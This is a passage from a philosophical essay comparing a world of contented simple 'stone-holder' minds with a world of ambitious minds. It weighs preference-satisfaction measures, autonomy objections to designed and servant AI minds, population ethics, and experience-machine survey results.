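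Zinke also doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, there is no reason to serve existing preferences first. The natural reasons for doing so concern autonomy or forming one's own preferences, and neither is an amount of satisfaction. One could answer that the theory does count these reasons, because people strongly prefer to form their own preferences, but the machine can change that preference too, and the maker of the stone-holders can leave it out.

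### Deciding that one's life is going well

On some theories, a person's own opinion of her life completely determines how well it goes. Social scientists often measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, examines the theory that well-being is this overall judgement. He argues that it is the same as Parfit's global theory, because people judge their lives by comparing them with what they want for their lives as a whole. On both theories, each person decides what makes her life go well.

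Suppose you decided yesterday that all that mattered was having studied some philosophy, which you had. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. According to the theory, your life has gone from as good as it could be to as bad as it could be, although only your opinion of it has changed.

Plant calls this problem whimsicality. In an earlier draft, *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (2020), he called it automaximisation, because anyone could reach the highest possible well-being just by deciding that they had. He says in the draft that he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true.

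He probably didn't succeed. Anyone can give his life full marks on a survey, but most people can't make themselves believe it. A defender of the theory could therefore count only sincere judgements. Plant answers with the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't stop believing that his actions are wrong, although he would like to. He sincerely judges that his life is going badly, but he didn't choose that judgement. If it determines his well-being, he has no real authority over how well his life goes. If his more reflective view determines it instead, Plant sees nothing to stop people from picking whatever standard they like. Even a sincere belief can be a poor guide, since someone might sincerely believe that his life is going well because Paris is the capital of France.

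The approving stone-holders are not whimsical, since they never change their minds. Someone else chose their standard and made sure they would meet it. But if it is absurd that I could make my life excellent by deciding that it is, it is just as absurd that someone else could make it excellent by deciding what I will think of it.

Plant points out that the summative rule escapes his objection because it counts the desires people have, not the ones they wish they had. Someone who wants a holiday in Tahiti can't satisfy that desire by deciding that he has been there. But a large weight on second-order preferences brings much of the problem back. When *w* is 10, an approving stone-holder gets 10 points from its stone and 50 from being glad to want it.

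Plant explains what has gone wrong by adapting a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is my life going well because I judge that it is, or do I judge that it is because it is going well? He finds the second answer much more plausible. If he is right, approval is at best a sign that a life is going well, and it is very weak evidence when the maker would have installed it whatever the life was like.

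### Where the approval came from

Someone who still wants approval to have authority can object that the stone-holders' approval is the wrong kind. Whether this objection changes the ranking depends on which preferences it rules out.

| Preferences ruled out | Simple mind | Ambitious mind | Higher-ranked world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 5*w* | 4 + 5*w* | Simple |
| The simple mind's approval | 10 | 4 + 5*w* | Ambitious, if *w* is above 1.2 |
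| Both minds' approval | 10 | 4 | Simple |
| Everything the simple mind wants | 0 | 4 + 5*w* | Ambitious |
| Everything either mind wants | 0 | 0 | Tie |

So the critic needs a test that the stone-holders fail and the ambitious minds pass, and he might look for it in how they came to have their preferences. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, observes that when we judge a person's welfare, we nearly always assume that her preferences are in some sense her own, though nobody is entirely self-made. The hard part is saying which causes of a preference are acceptable, as Dietz's cases of hypnosis also suggest.

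Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, tries to say this for AI systems that people might one day create as servants. He assumes that these systems matter morally, enjoy serving and could leave whenever they liked. They have wanted to serve from their first moment, so nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. He still thinks that creating them would impair their autonomy. He borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises an easygoing graduate student until she has the same outlook as her most industrious colleague. Only the colleague seems autonomous, and because the two now think alike, the difference must lie in their histories.

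On Mele's account, as Bales interprets it, a maker who gives a new mind a desire it can't in practice shed has compelled it to have that desire. Humans may start life with desires like this, such as the desire for food, but they also have many others that they can shed or that develop later. A servant with no desires unrelated to serving has nothing that could lead it to change. The stone-holder's desire is compelled for the same reason. Approval makes its position worse, since a mind with no opinion about its desire might at least come to disapprove of it.

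Bales instead prefers the view that an influence on someone's desires is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for her agency. The servants in his example want to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, so all their desires derive from somebody else's. This complaint doesn't fit the stone-holder, whose stone is of no use to anyone. Schwitzgebel and Garza criticise servants that would give up their existence to satisfy a trivial human desire, on the grounds that they lack self-respect. The stone-holder is unlike these servants too, because it gives up nothing by holding a stone.

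Bales suspects that a designed mind can be autonomous if its designer aimed for it to flourish and left it substantial freedom to decide how. A maker who created stone-holders for their own sake might meet the first condition, but the stone-holders have no such freedom. However, Bales is discussing minds about as sophisticated as ours. People bred labradors to enjoy fetching, and he thinks that respecting a labrador's agency plausibly requires something quite different. If a stone-holder is more like a labrador than a person, perhaps it has little autonomy to impair.

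If two stone-holders are identical except that one was designed and the other came about by a freak accident, a history test that discounts only the first one's approval makes the second better off by 5 points a year, which is very hard to believe. More plausibly, the history affects whether the designer acted wrongly. Bales argues that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off overall. A husband can wrong his wife by secretly changing her restaurant order to something healthier, and a couple would act wrongly if they had a child in order to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life was better than no life. But even if making the stone-holders was wrong, it doesn't follow that their lives are bad or that their world is worse. Bales also says that autonomy is a central good in a life well lived, but a critic who relies on this is no longer appealing to what the inhabitants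 want.

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends making robots that want to do laundry. He agrees that it is wrong to give an existing person servile desires against her will, but he thinks designing a mind from scratch is different. He argues that if the robot is capable of autonomy, we respect that autonomy by letting the robot pursue its harmless aim, and if it isn't, it has no autonomy to violate. Bales would presumably reply that the robot may be capable of autonomy but that its design has impaired that autonomy.

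Petersen also distinguishes adding a contented simple mind to the world from substituting it for a more fulfilled one. He finds it hard to say that adding one makes the world worse, since this would imply that the world gets a little worse each time a dolphin is born. The choice between the two worlds is a substitution, because one million minds would exist instead of the other million. Petersen thinks a consequentialist facing that choice would surely pick the minds with the better lives. His argument therefore defends creating stone-holders when the alternative is creating nobody, but it doesn't settle which million should exist.

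### Reflection

A critic could instead ask whether the approval would survive full information and careful thought. L. W. Sumner, whose theory Plant discusses, holds that someone isn't doing well if he is satisfied only because he doesn't know that his partner is unfaithful. The stone-holders' satisfaction doesn't depend on this kind of ignorance, because they have their stones, know that they do, and aren't missing any information that would disappoint them.

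The ambitious minds' scores are at greater risk. If a novelist learned that four of her ten goals would fail, she might stop caring whether she was ambitious, and her score would fall from 9 to 4 with *w* at 1. If she came to wish, with strength 5, that she had easier goals, her score would fall to −1. A test that replaced people's actual opinions with informed ones could therefore increase the simple world's lead.

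Proper reflection might require the stone-holder to know what novels and theorems are like, but a mind that could appreciate them would no longer be a stone-holder. This is the same difficulty that arose with Mill's judges. Plant raises a similar doubt about fully informed desires in general. If a perfectly rational version of you would want to go to the opera and you don't, it isn't clear that going would be good for you.

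Plant accepts that fully informed desires are at least stable, because no further information could change them. But the grass-counter's desire might be just as stable, and making a stone-holder's approval more stable doesn't change the fact that it is approval of holding a stone.

Philosophers more often apply tests of this kind to people who have come to accept oppression. Many who think well-being depends on people's own attitudes would set aside that acceptance and ask what those people would favour under better conditions. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that using ideal conditions of autonomy to erase or replace their attitudes is a mistake. If that is right about people who once had other hopes, overruling a stone-holder, which never had other hopes, is even harder to justify.

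### Room to change

A third kind of test is whether a mind could still change its values. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) mentions, as a possible objection to creating willing servants, that they would have no chance to reflect on their values and modify them. Petersen agrees that being able to reject one's own desires is plausibly part of being a person. He expects a well-designed laundry robot to find giving up laundry at least as hard as humans find giving up food or sex, though he adds that Gandhi and celibate priests have managed it. If the robot did give up laundry, making it continue would be slavery.

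The maker of the approving simple world could satisfy this requirement with little loss to the world's total. Suppose every stone-holder can put down its stone and take up something else, and one in a thousand does so and becomes an ambitious mind. Nearly all the inhabitants still spend their lives holding stones. With *w* at 1, the world's total falls from 15 million to 14,994,000, compared with 9 million for the ambitious world.

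The critic may answer that an ability means little to a mind with no motive to use it. The maker could add some curiosity, but then the stone-holders would have a further preference, which a stone might not satisfy, and they would no longer be the simple minds of the example. If they tried other things and nearly all came back to their stones, that would be some evidence that the stone suits them, and stronger evidence than approval they were made with. However, the maker also decides how curious they are, so a critic could always say that a little more curiosity would have changed the result.

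The ambitious minds need to pass this test too, and the example doesn't guarantee that they do. Someone who can't stop wanting to be ambitious, however miserable it makes her, is no more able to change than a stone-holder. If both kinds of mind fail, neither one's approval counts, and the scores return to 10 and 4.

### Minds with no opinion

If an original stone-holder wants only to be holding its stone at that moment, it has no view of its life as a whole. On theories that base well-being only on such views, its well-being could be zero, or it could have no level of well-being at all.

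Plant thinks these theories imply that a simple mind with no opinion of itself has no level of well-being. In the earlier draft, Plant compares asking about the well-being of a dog named Fido to asking how much money Fido has in the bank. Fido has no account, so the answer is undefined rather than zero.

Plant shows what is wrong with this by imagining that you are cold and set Fido on fire to keep warm. Fido howls and clearly suffers, but he can't judge that his life as a whole is going worse. The theory therefore implies that you haven't made him worse off. It implies the same about infants and people whose cognitive disabilities prevent them from assessing their lives. Plant reasonably finds these implications absurd.

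Whether a stone-holder's well-being is zero or undefined affects how the two worlds compare. Suppose the only global preference anyone has is the ambitious minds' wish to be ambitious. If a stone-holder's well-being is zero, the ambitious world leads by 5 million to 0 in total and by 5 to 0 on average. If it is undefined, the simple world has no average, and its total is the same as an empty planet's. Someone who adds up well-being will still prefer the ambitious world, but the stone-holders then lose because nothing that happens to them counts, so replacing their stones with hot coals wouldn't make their world any worse.

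Plant considers several ways to avoid this result. A defender could insist that all sentient creatures assess their lives. Plant takes recognising oneself in a mirror as a rough test of the self-awareness this would need. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed, but giant pandas and sea lions have failed. A defender could instead ask what Fido would say if he could assess his life. But a dog able to answer would be a very different dog, and one could equally ask what Mount Everest would say if it could assess its existence. A defender could also accept that Fido has no well-being, but Plant thinks that would require much stronger independent reasons to believe the theory than we have.

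The remaining suggestion is that happiness is good for every sentient creature, and that satisfaction with life is an additional good for those who can judge their lives. Plant objects that this abandons the idea that people decide what is good for them, since happiness would be good for them whatever they thought of it.

In the draft, Plant adds an argument about our ancestors. The first individual able to judge its life had parents who were almost as clever, and it would be strange if well-being consisted of one thing for the parents and two for the child. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the ability might develop by degrees and matter more as it develops. A theory that ties well-being to pleasure also has to allow for a first creature that could feel pleasure.

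A preference theorist can handle Fido's case more simply by counting his first-order desires. Plant notes in the draft that animals have such desires, so the summative rule applies to them. Fido very strongly wants the pain to stop, so he is doing very badly. But if first-order desires count for minds with no opinion, the stone-holder regains its 10 points.

The theorist must then say what happens to the first-order desires of minds that do have opinions about themselves. If opinions replace those desires, an ambitious mind scores only 5 and the simple world ranks higher. A stone-holder that began to approve of itself, with strength 1, would also fall from 10 to 1, although it had lost nothing and gained a satisfied wish. If opinions add to first-order desires, the simple mind scores 10 and the ambitious mind 4 + 5*w*, and the critic again needs a reason to give opinions extra weight.

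He might instead count the lack of an opinion as a loss. With *w* at 1, deducting more than one point would put the stone-holder below the ambitious mind's 9. But the stone-holder doesn't want to have an opinion about itself, so the deduction has no basis in a preference theory. The same deduction would apply to a newborn baby that was warm, fed and asleep. Its parents may hope it will one day have views about what sort of person to be, but they won't think it is badly off for not having them yet.

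## How to measure satisfaction across minds with different wants

The simple world ranks higher only under certain measures of satisfaction and certain guesses about how strong each want is. The running example simply stipulates a strength of 10 for the desire for a stone and 2 for each ambitious goal. If each goal instead has strength *s*, six successes and four failures total 6*s* − 4*s* = 2*s*, which is more than 10 when *s* is above 5. The ambitious world would then rank higher even if nobody had preferences about preferences.

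A goal of strength 5 is only half as strong as the desire for the stone, so this is not an unreasonable assumption about any single goal. But the ten goals together would have a strength of 50, five times the stone-holder's total. It is unclear whether a mind that wants more things also wants more in total, or just divides the same amount among them. If it divides a total of 10 among ten goals, each has strength 1 and the mind scores only 2.

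### Shares and sums

The simplest measure is the percentage of a mind's preferences that are satisfied, which is 100 for the stone-holder and 60 for the ambitious mind. This doesn't require comparing the strength of preferences between minds, but it ignores differences in strength within a mind. Greaves and Lederman (2016) object in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that someone who wants a good job very much and a bicycle slightly would do equally well by this measure whether she got the job or the bicycle.

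Weighting the percentage by strength avoids this objection, but there are other ways to combine satisfied and frustrated desires. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that desire theorists have to choose one. The claim that it is better to have a desire satisfied than frustrated isn't enough to determine whether gaining a new desire is good, or how well off anyone is. He considers four principles.

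| Principle | What it measures | Simple mind | Ambitious mind | Ambitious mind ahead when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Strength of satisfied desires | 10 | 6*s* = 12 | *s* is above 1.67 |
| Proportionalism | Satisfied strength as a share of all strength | 1 | 0.6 | never |
| Differentialism | Satisfied strength minus frustrated strength | 10 | 2*s* = 4 | *s* is above 5 |
| Antifrustrationism | Minus the strength of frustrated desires | 0 | −4*s* = −8 | never |

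Differentialism is the summative rule used so far. At a strength of 2, only totalism favours the ambitious mind, and it does so because it doesn't count unsatisfied wants.

Proportionalism favours simple minds most strongly, because a stone-holder already has the highest possible score and wanting something else could only lower it. Hemmerich tests the principles on Anna, who is so depressed that she has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day. She does, so proportionalism and antifrustrationism both imply that she is as well off as anyone could be. Totalism and differentialism give her a positive score, but a much lower one than she could have if she had more desires and satisfied them.

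Anna's case is good evidence against proportionalism, but it shows less about the stone-holder. Anna used to care about other things, and people will probably picture her as miserable, whereas the stone-holder has lost nothing and may be enjoying itself. Yet proportionalism rates them as equally well off. It also implies that a stone-holder whose desire has strength 0.001 is as well off as one whose desire has strength 10.

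Even more strangely, proportionalism implies that a mind that is doing badly can get a better score by gaining a want that isn't met. Suppose someone's only attitude is an aversion of strength 10 to a noise that never stops. His score is −10 divided by 10, or −1, the lowest possible. If he also comes to want, with strength 10, a cure that doesn't exist, his score rises to −10 divided by 20, or −0.5.

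Like Skow, Hemmerich allows for partly satisfied desires. On his scale from 0 to 1, differentialism gives a desire of strength *D* that is satisfied to degree *S* a value of *D*(2*S* − 1), so a half-satisfied desire has a value of 0. If the ambitious mind's four unmet goals are each satisfied to degree *S*, its score is 4 + 16*S*, which is more than 10 when *S* is above 0.375. A woman who has been a fairly good parent and has half finished her novel may therefore be better off than a stone-holder.

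The same standard could also lower the score for her successes, since the novel she finished may not be all she hoped for. If each of the six is satisfied only to degree 0.9, they contribute 9.6 instead of 12. And a theorem that is 40% proved may be no use to her.

### Desires that are satisfied from the start

Hemmerich calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when the person forms it. His main example is Gertrude, who at the age of 80 forms the desire to live past 70. She has merely acquired a desire, and isn't grateful or glad about her age. All four principles except antifrustrationism imply that this normally makes her better off. They also imply that she gains again if she goes on to want to live past 65, then 60, then 55, which is very hard to believe.

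A stone-holder that comes into existence with a stone in its hand also has a trivially satisfied desire, so the example seems to count against giving it 10 points. But someone who accepts those points could also use trivially satisfied desires to raise scores in the ambitious world, though no critic of the simple world would want to win that way. The maker of the ambitious minds could give each of them a desire, of strength 7, to have lived past the age of five. On its sixth birthday, each would then score 11 instead of 4 and be better off than a stone-holder.

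One could refuse to count trivially satisfied desires, meaning those already satisfied when they form. Hemmerich replies with the case of Dorothy, who strongly wants to live past 50. It would be odd if this desire counted if she formed it a second before her birthday but not if she formed it on the day. Similarly, a maker could get around the rule by creating each stone-holder empty-handed and giving it the stone a second later.

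A stricter rule that also excluded desires almost certain to be satisfied in the future would imply that eating your favourite lunch does you no good if you were sure of getting it. Excluding only the desires that will be satisfied without anyone trying doesn't help either. In Hemmerich's example, Eve wants to see her friend Florence. Under this rule, their meeting counts if they arrange to have coffee, but not if they are unknowingly on the same train and are bound to meet when they get off.

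Preferences about preferences would help here only if many people were averse to having trivially satisfied desires, which Hemmerich doubts. Even then, enough of these desires would outweigh the aversion unless preferences about preferences took priority, and that priority would need the same defence as the weight *w*.

Hemmerich stipulates that Gertrude feels nothing about having passed 70, so part of the objection's force comes from the lack of any pleasure, as with Kate and the red tree. The objection is therefore weaker when applied to a stone-holder that enjoys its stone. The example still shows that we can't learn how well a life is going by counting satisfied desires, because anyone can have as many of them as she likes.

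### Where the strengths come from

Economists usually infer the strength of a preference from choices. If a novelist would give up a certainty of proving her theorem for a 50% chance of finishing her novel, we learn something about how much each matters to her. With enough of these choices, and if they are consistent, we can assign a number to each outcome. But the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, because the numbers would fit her choices equally well if we doubled them all or added 100 to each.

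Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, points out that people's choices between gambles don't provide enough information for a theory that adds up satisfaction. He imagines two people who both prefer a brownie to ice cream. Whatever gambles we offer them, each will choose the one with the better chance of a brownie, even if one of them cares a lot and the other hardly at all. If there is only one brownie, a utilitarian needs to know who cares more.

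The stone-holder is in the same position, since it distinguishes only two outcomes, having the stone and not having it. Unlike the novelist, it has no goals to trade against each other, so it would make the same choices whether its desire had a strength of 1, 10 or 1,000. A strength of 10 must therefore measure something besides choice, such as how intensely the stone-holder wants its stone, and Pruss doubts that such intensities have numerical values.

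It may be possible to compare satisfaction across minds with different wants. Greaves and Lederman suggest that there might be facts about how strongly different people want things, since we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, also thinks the solution is to distinguish preferences from desires. But even if these facts exist, a parent judges them from faces, voices and long acquaintance with children, and nobody knows what evidence to look for in a mind that wants only a stone.

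### Giving every mind the same range

Another approach, the zero-one rule, gives every mind a scale of the same length, with 1 at the top of its preference ranking and 0 at the bottom. Hausman (1995) argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that anyone who takes preference satisfaction literally has to use this rule. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can have less satisfaction than the other. Placing Jill lower than Ira would mean counting some good other than satisfaction.

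Under this rule, a stone-holder with its stone scores 1. An ambitious mind that cares only about its ten equally strong goals and achieves six scores 0.6, however strong the goals are. If we include its wish to be ambitious and multiply that wish's weight by *w*, the score is (12 + 5*w*)/(20 + 5*w*), which approaches 1 as *w* grows but never reaches it. So if Hausman is right about the rule, neither stronger goals nor extra weight for second-order preferences can make the ambitious world score higher.

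Ambitious minds score lower on this scale, because its top is the best outcome a person has conceived. A novelist who can imagine writing forty masterpieces is further from the top than one who can imagine writing only three. Hausman accepts that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off. He takes this as a reason to reject the view that well-being is preference satisfaction, rather than to measure satisfaction differently. A commenter on an online summary of the paper adds that, if bacteria have preferences, the rule would make moving one bacterium from its worst state to its best as good as doing the same for a human.

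Hausman's argument treats satisfaction as a fraction, so it gives the same ranking as proportionalism. A differentialist can reply that a person who wants many things badly and gets none of them has more frustrated desire than someone who wanted only a biscuit and didn't get it. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub also rejects the claim that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She adds that if a theory of well-being must permit ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories may fail too.

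Another way to put minds on a common scale is to equalize the variance of their scores, a measure of how widely the scores for different outcomes are spread. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively favours this rule, though it is mainly about comparing moral theories. Suppose that each desire in the example has an independent 50% chance of being satisfied. If the desire for the stone has strength 10, equalizing the variance gives each ambitious goal a strength of about 3.2, compared with 1 when the range is equalized.

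| Goals met out of ten | Simple mind | Ambitious mind, equal range | Ambitious mind, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 10 | 4 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 6 | 19.0 |

Equal variance therefore favours the ambitious mind once it meets seven goals. The difference arises because meeting all ten goals, or none, is very unlikely, so most outcomes fall near the middle of the ambitious mind's range. But the argument for equal variance is that it gives each theory equal influence on a decision. That is a sensible aim when several parties must decide together, though it is not obviously a way to measure how much each party gets from the result.

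A third possibility is to count positions in each mind's ranking, which Greaves and Lederman mention as an alternative to their main subject. If we count from the bottom and treat ties as one position, the stone-holder is in position 2 of 2, and an ambitious mind that has met six equally strong goals is in position 7 of 11. If a higher number means being better off, even an ambitious mind that met only two goals would be better off than the stone-holder. If we count from the top instead, the stone-holder is better off. Hausman objects that the number of positions depends on how finely we divide the alternatives, and this example seems to support his objection.

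### Preferring to be someone else

We could ask people which mind they would rather be, instead of measuring each mind separately. Harsanyi proposed imagining having one person's circumstances and tastes, then another's, and comparing the two. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena has an ordinary preference for eating meat over fish, while Laurence prefers fish. Makena might also have an extended preference for being herself, with her own tastes, eating meat, over being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish.

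In the running example, the choice is between being a stone-holder that wants only its stone and has it, or an ambitious mind that achieves six of its ten goals. Because the options include different sets of wants, an extended preference is partly a preference about preferences. Here it helps determine the scores themselves, rather than adding 5*w* to one of them. If everyone would rather be the ambitious mind, this method implies that the ambitious mind is better off, even if *w* is zero.

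Stone-holders have no extended preferences, so they would have no say in this. If we gave them some, they might well prefer to be stone-holders. Harsanyi thought such disagreements would disappear if we described the options fully enough, including the causes of people's tastes.

Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values understanding more than money, while Neil values money more. Olga would rather be an academic, with an academic's tastes and the upbringing that produced them, than a banker with a banker's tastes and upbringing. Neil would rather be the banker. Learning what caused their preferences doesn't make them agree, because Olga still sees little value in wanting money and getting it.

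Olga might even think that if she had a banker's tastes, she would be better off as a frustrated academic than as a satisfied banker. A novelist could similarly think that if she had to be a stone-holder, she would rather be one that had lost its stone, since longing is at least less complacent. If everyone agreed with her, the method would imply that stone-holders are better off without their stones, which a preference theory can't accept because a stone is all they want.

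We could say that one life is better than another only if all fully informed and rational people would prefer it. But if such people can disagree about whether to be Olga or Neil, neither life is better. Among millions of people, someone will disagree about almost any pair of lives, so hardly any two people would be comparable.

If we instead assume that rational people never disagree, the theory becomes circular. A preference would then be rational because it matches the facts about who is better off, and those facts would consist in what rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because a person with true beliefs about mathematics believes it. They conclude that extended preferences make sense but can't give preference theorists the comparisons they need.

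Adler's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014) raises other objections to Harsanyi's method, including that some attributes are essential to a person, so you couldn't acquire them and still be yourself. A novelist who tries to imagine having only one want may be trying to imagine a different person, not herself. Greaves and Lederman think this difficulty can be avoided, because someone can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus without believing that he could be either.

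Adler also points out that people can prefer to be someone for reasons unrelated to well-being. This seems a more serious problem for critics of the simple world. If you would rather be the novelist because her life is more admirable, your preference isn't evidence that she is better off. If you would rather be her because you think she is better off, then, as Hausman says of such cases, your belief explains your preference, and the preference can't make the belief true.

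Adler's solution is to replace empathy with sympathy. The spectator cares about the stone-holder and considers what would be good for it, rather than imagining being it. That should at least stop the novelist from wishing the stone-holder had lost its stone. But Adler's spectators also rely on their judgements about who is better off, and Greaves and Lederman think this gives up the attempt to base well-being on preferences. Sympathy may still be the right way to compare the two lives for people who don't need a preference theory to be true.

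### Goals that nobody can finish

Many ambitions have no end point. Suppose one of the ambitious mind's four unmet goals is to understand numbers as well as possible. If we count each desire as either satisfied or not, this one stays unsatisfied for as long as the mind lives, and the mind's score stays at 4 whether it proves no theorems or a hundred.

Counting her progress seems better. If the goal is satisfied to degree *S*, it adds 4*S* to her score of 4, so her score approaches 8 as she learns more but never passes it, and a stone-holder stays ahead of her. We could put her ahead by counting each theorem as a new satisfied desire of strength 2. Her other nine goals give her 6, so a third theorem in the same year would bring her to 12. But then we could also count a stone-holder's desire as a separate desire for each minute of the year, and its total would grow much faster than hers.

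Her score also depends on how her goal is worded. If she wants to understand everything about numbers, she fails every year. If she wants to keep understanding more, she succeeds in any year when she learns something, and her score is 8. Most mathematicians probably want both to some extent and have never needed to choose between them.

A goal with no upper limit causes a different problem for the zero-one rule, which has to assign 1 to the top of each mind's scale. If a mind's scale extends infinitely far in both directions, every outcome is infinitely far from each end, and Hausman concludes that comparison is impossible. We can restore a top by supposing each further theorem matters less to her than the last, so that the total value of her theorems approaches a limit. That may be true of some people, but we shouldn't assume it just to make the rule work.

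So a preference theory may underrate open-ended goals by treating them as failures, or make their value depend on how someone phrases them. This is a reason to doubt the ambitious mind's 4, but it doesn't establish the right number, which could be lower if the mind finds its lack of progress painful.

### A hundred stone-holders for each ambitious mind

Simple minds might need even fewer resources than the earlier ratio of ten to one suggests. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider the possibility that mass-produced digital minds would have very strong claims to resources because they would collectively benefit so much. If the resources for one ambitious mind could support a hundred stone-holders, the totals would be 1,000 for the stone-holders and 4 for the ambitious mind.

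Giving second-order preferences extra weight reverses this ranking only if 4 + 5*w* exceeds 1,000, which requires *w* to be above 199.2. At that weight, an ambitious mind that failed at every goal would still score 976, so its successes and failures would hardly affect its score. We could instead discount the desire for a stone as less worth having, but its fittingness *f* would have to be below 0.004, compared with 0.4 when the populations were equal. Stronger goals could also reverse the ranking, but each would need a strength above 500. Even totalism, which favoured the ambitious mind by 12 to 10, now favours the stone-holders by 1,000 to 12.

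This looks like the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough lives of muzak and potatoes would be better than ten billion excellent ones. Parfit compares the addition behind it to two bottles, each more than half full, that together hold more than one full bottle. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* notes that Henry Sidgwick had already seen the implication in 1874.

On the original scores, though, each stone-holder has 10 and the ambitious mind has 4, so each member of the larger population is also better off, and the example isn't a case of the Repugnant Conclusion. It becomes one only if we lower the stone-holder's score. Suppose that *f* is 0.1, so that each stone-holder gets 1.

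| | 100 simple minds, *f* = 1 | 100 simple minds, *f* = 0.1 | 1 ambitious mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 4 |
| Average | 10 | 1 | 4 |

A critic who thinks stone-holders are badly off can therefore win the comparison of equal populations and still lose this one. The critic needs something like Kraut's separate orders of value, which Parfit (2016) calls lexical superiority and tries to defend in a strong form. If satisfied ambition were lexically superior to satisfied stone-holding, adding stone-holders could never make their world the better one. But six successes out of ten would have to provide enough of the superior good, and the argument for that has to rest on the worth of what the minds want, not on the sum of their satisfaction.

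The critic could also move the zero point. Pruss says a theory of this kind must have one, since adding minds above zero is good and adding minds below it is bad. Subtracting the same amount from every mind doesn't affect the ranking when the populations are equal, but it can reverse the ranking when a hundred stone-holders are compared with one ambitious mind. Suppose a life needs a score of 2 before it is worth adding to the world. If *f* is 0.1, each stone-holder is now at −1 and the ambitious mind is at 2, so the ambitious world ranks higher, with a total of 2 against −100.

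Raising the zero doesn't work if the stone-holders keep their full 10 points. It would have to rise by more than 10.06 points to put the ambitious world ahead. Both populations would then be below zero, so an empty world would be better than either, and the ambitious world would rank higher than the stone-holders' world only because it contained fewer minds that were not worth adding.

An average view avoids the problem of numbers, since a hundred stone-holders have the same average as one. On the original scores it ranks the simple world higher, by 10 to 4, and *w* again needs to be only above 1.2 to reverse this. If *f* is 0.1, the ambitious world is ahead by 4 to 1, however many stone-holders there are. So the view suits someone who has already shown that a stone-holder is worse off than an ambitious mind, but it doesn't help to show that.

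Averaging, like adding, has difficulties. Kitcher points out in *Parfit's Puzzle* that it can favour a world with only one or two people. A world with one ambitious mind that achieved all ten of its goals, and so scored 20, would rank above a world of a million minds who each scored 19. Averaging can also count against ambitious minds who are doing well. Adding a novelist with a score of 8 to a world of stone-holders would lower the average, so the view implies that it would be better not to create her, although she would be glad to be alive and no stone-holder would notice.

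## What judgments about experience machines show

People on every side of this dispute have to either justify or explain away the judgment that the simple world is worse. That judgment is about minds nobody has met, and there is no known answer to check it against. But philosophers have surveyed people about a similar judgment, that a blissful life inside a machine is worse than an ordinary one, and the results suggest some ways such judgments go wrong.

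### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you think they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He suggested that we want to do things, not just seem to do them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person. He thought someone who had floated in a tank for years would not be brave, witty or kind.

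Refusing to plug into an experience machine doesn't prove that hedonism is false, since most people might want something that does them no good. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi says the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. If most people would give up a great deal of pleasure to live in reality, perhaps the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them. Someone could likewise argue that the best explanation of people's dislike of a world of satisfied simple minds is that it is worse. Each argument fails if something else better explains the reaction it starts from.

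### Starting inside the machine

One rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested it by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine because they had been mistaken for someone else. In the version that *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, the person telling them this apologises and says that any unpleasantness so far was only a preface to greater pleasure, like queuing for concert tickets. The student can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to real life.

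Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in an experience machine and to choose between staying and leaving for real life. Twenty-four students answered each version of the question. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. When De Brigard said only that real life was not at all like the life they had known, 59% chose to stay.

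The prison result shows little about status quo bias, because hardly anyone wants to go to prison. The Monaco result is more interesting, since half the students chose to stay in the machine even though reality offered them a fortune. But that was only twelve of twenty-four people, and leaving the machine also meant leaving everyone they knew. Basil Smith criticised the study partly for this reason. In his own survey, which covered two countries and a wider range of people, 71% chose to stay when he emphasised that they would have to start a new life in reality.

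These people weren't obviously irrational. Someone who won't exchange her friends for strangers may simply be attached to her friends, even if they turn out to be simulated. Her attachment is much like the reason for refusing Heathwood's Brand-New Life. Whether it is a bias or a good reason, it explains why someone would be reluctant to move from one life to another, but it gives no reason to think the other life is bad for someone who has always lived it.

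### Taking out the distractions

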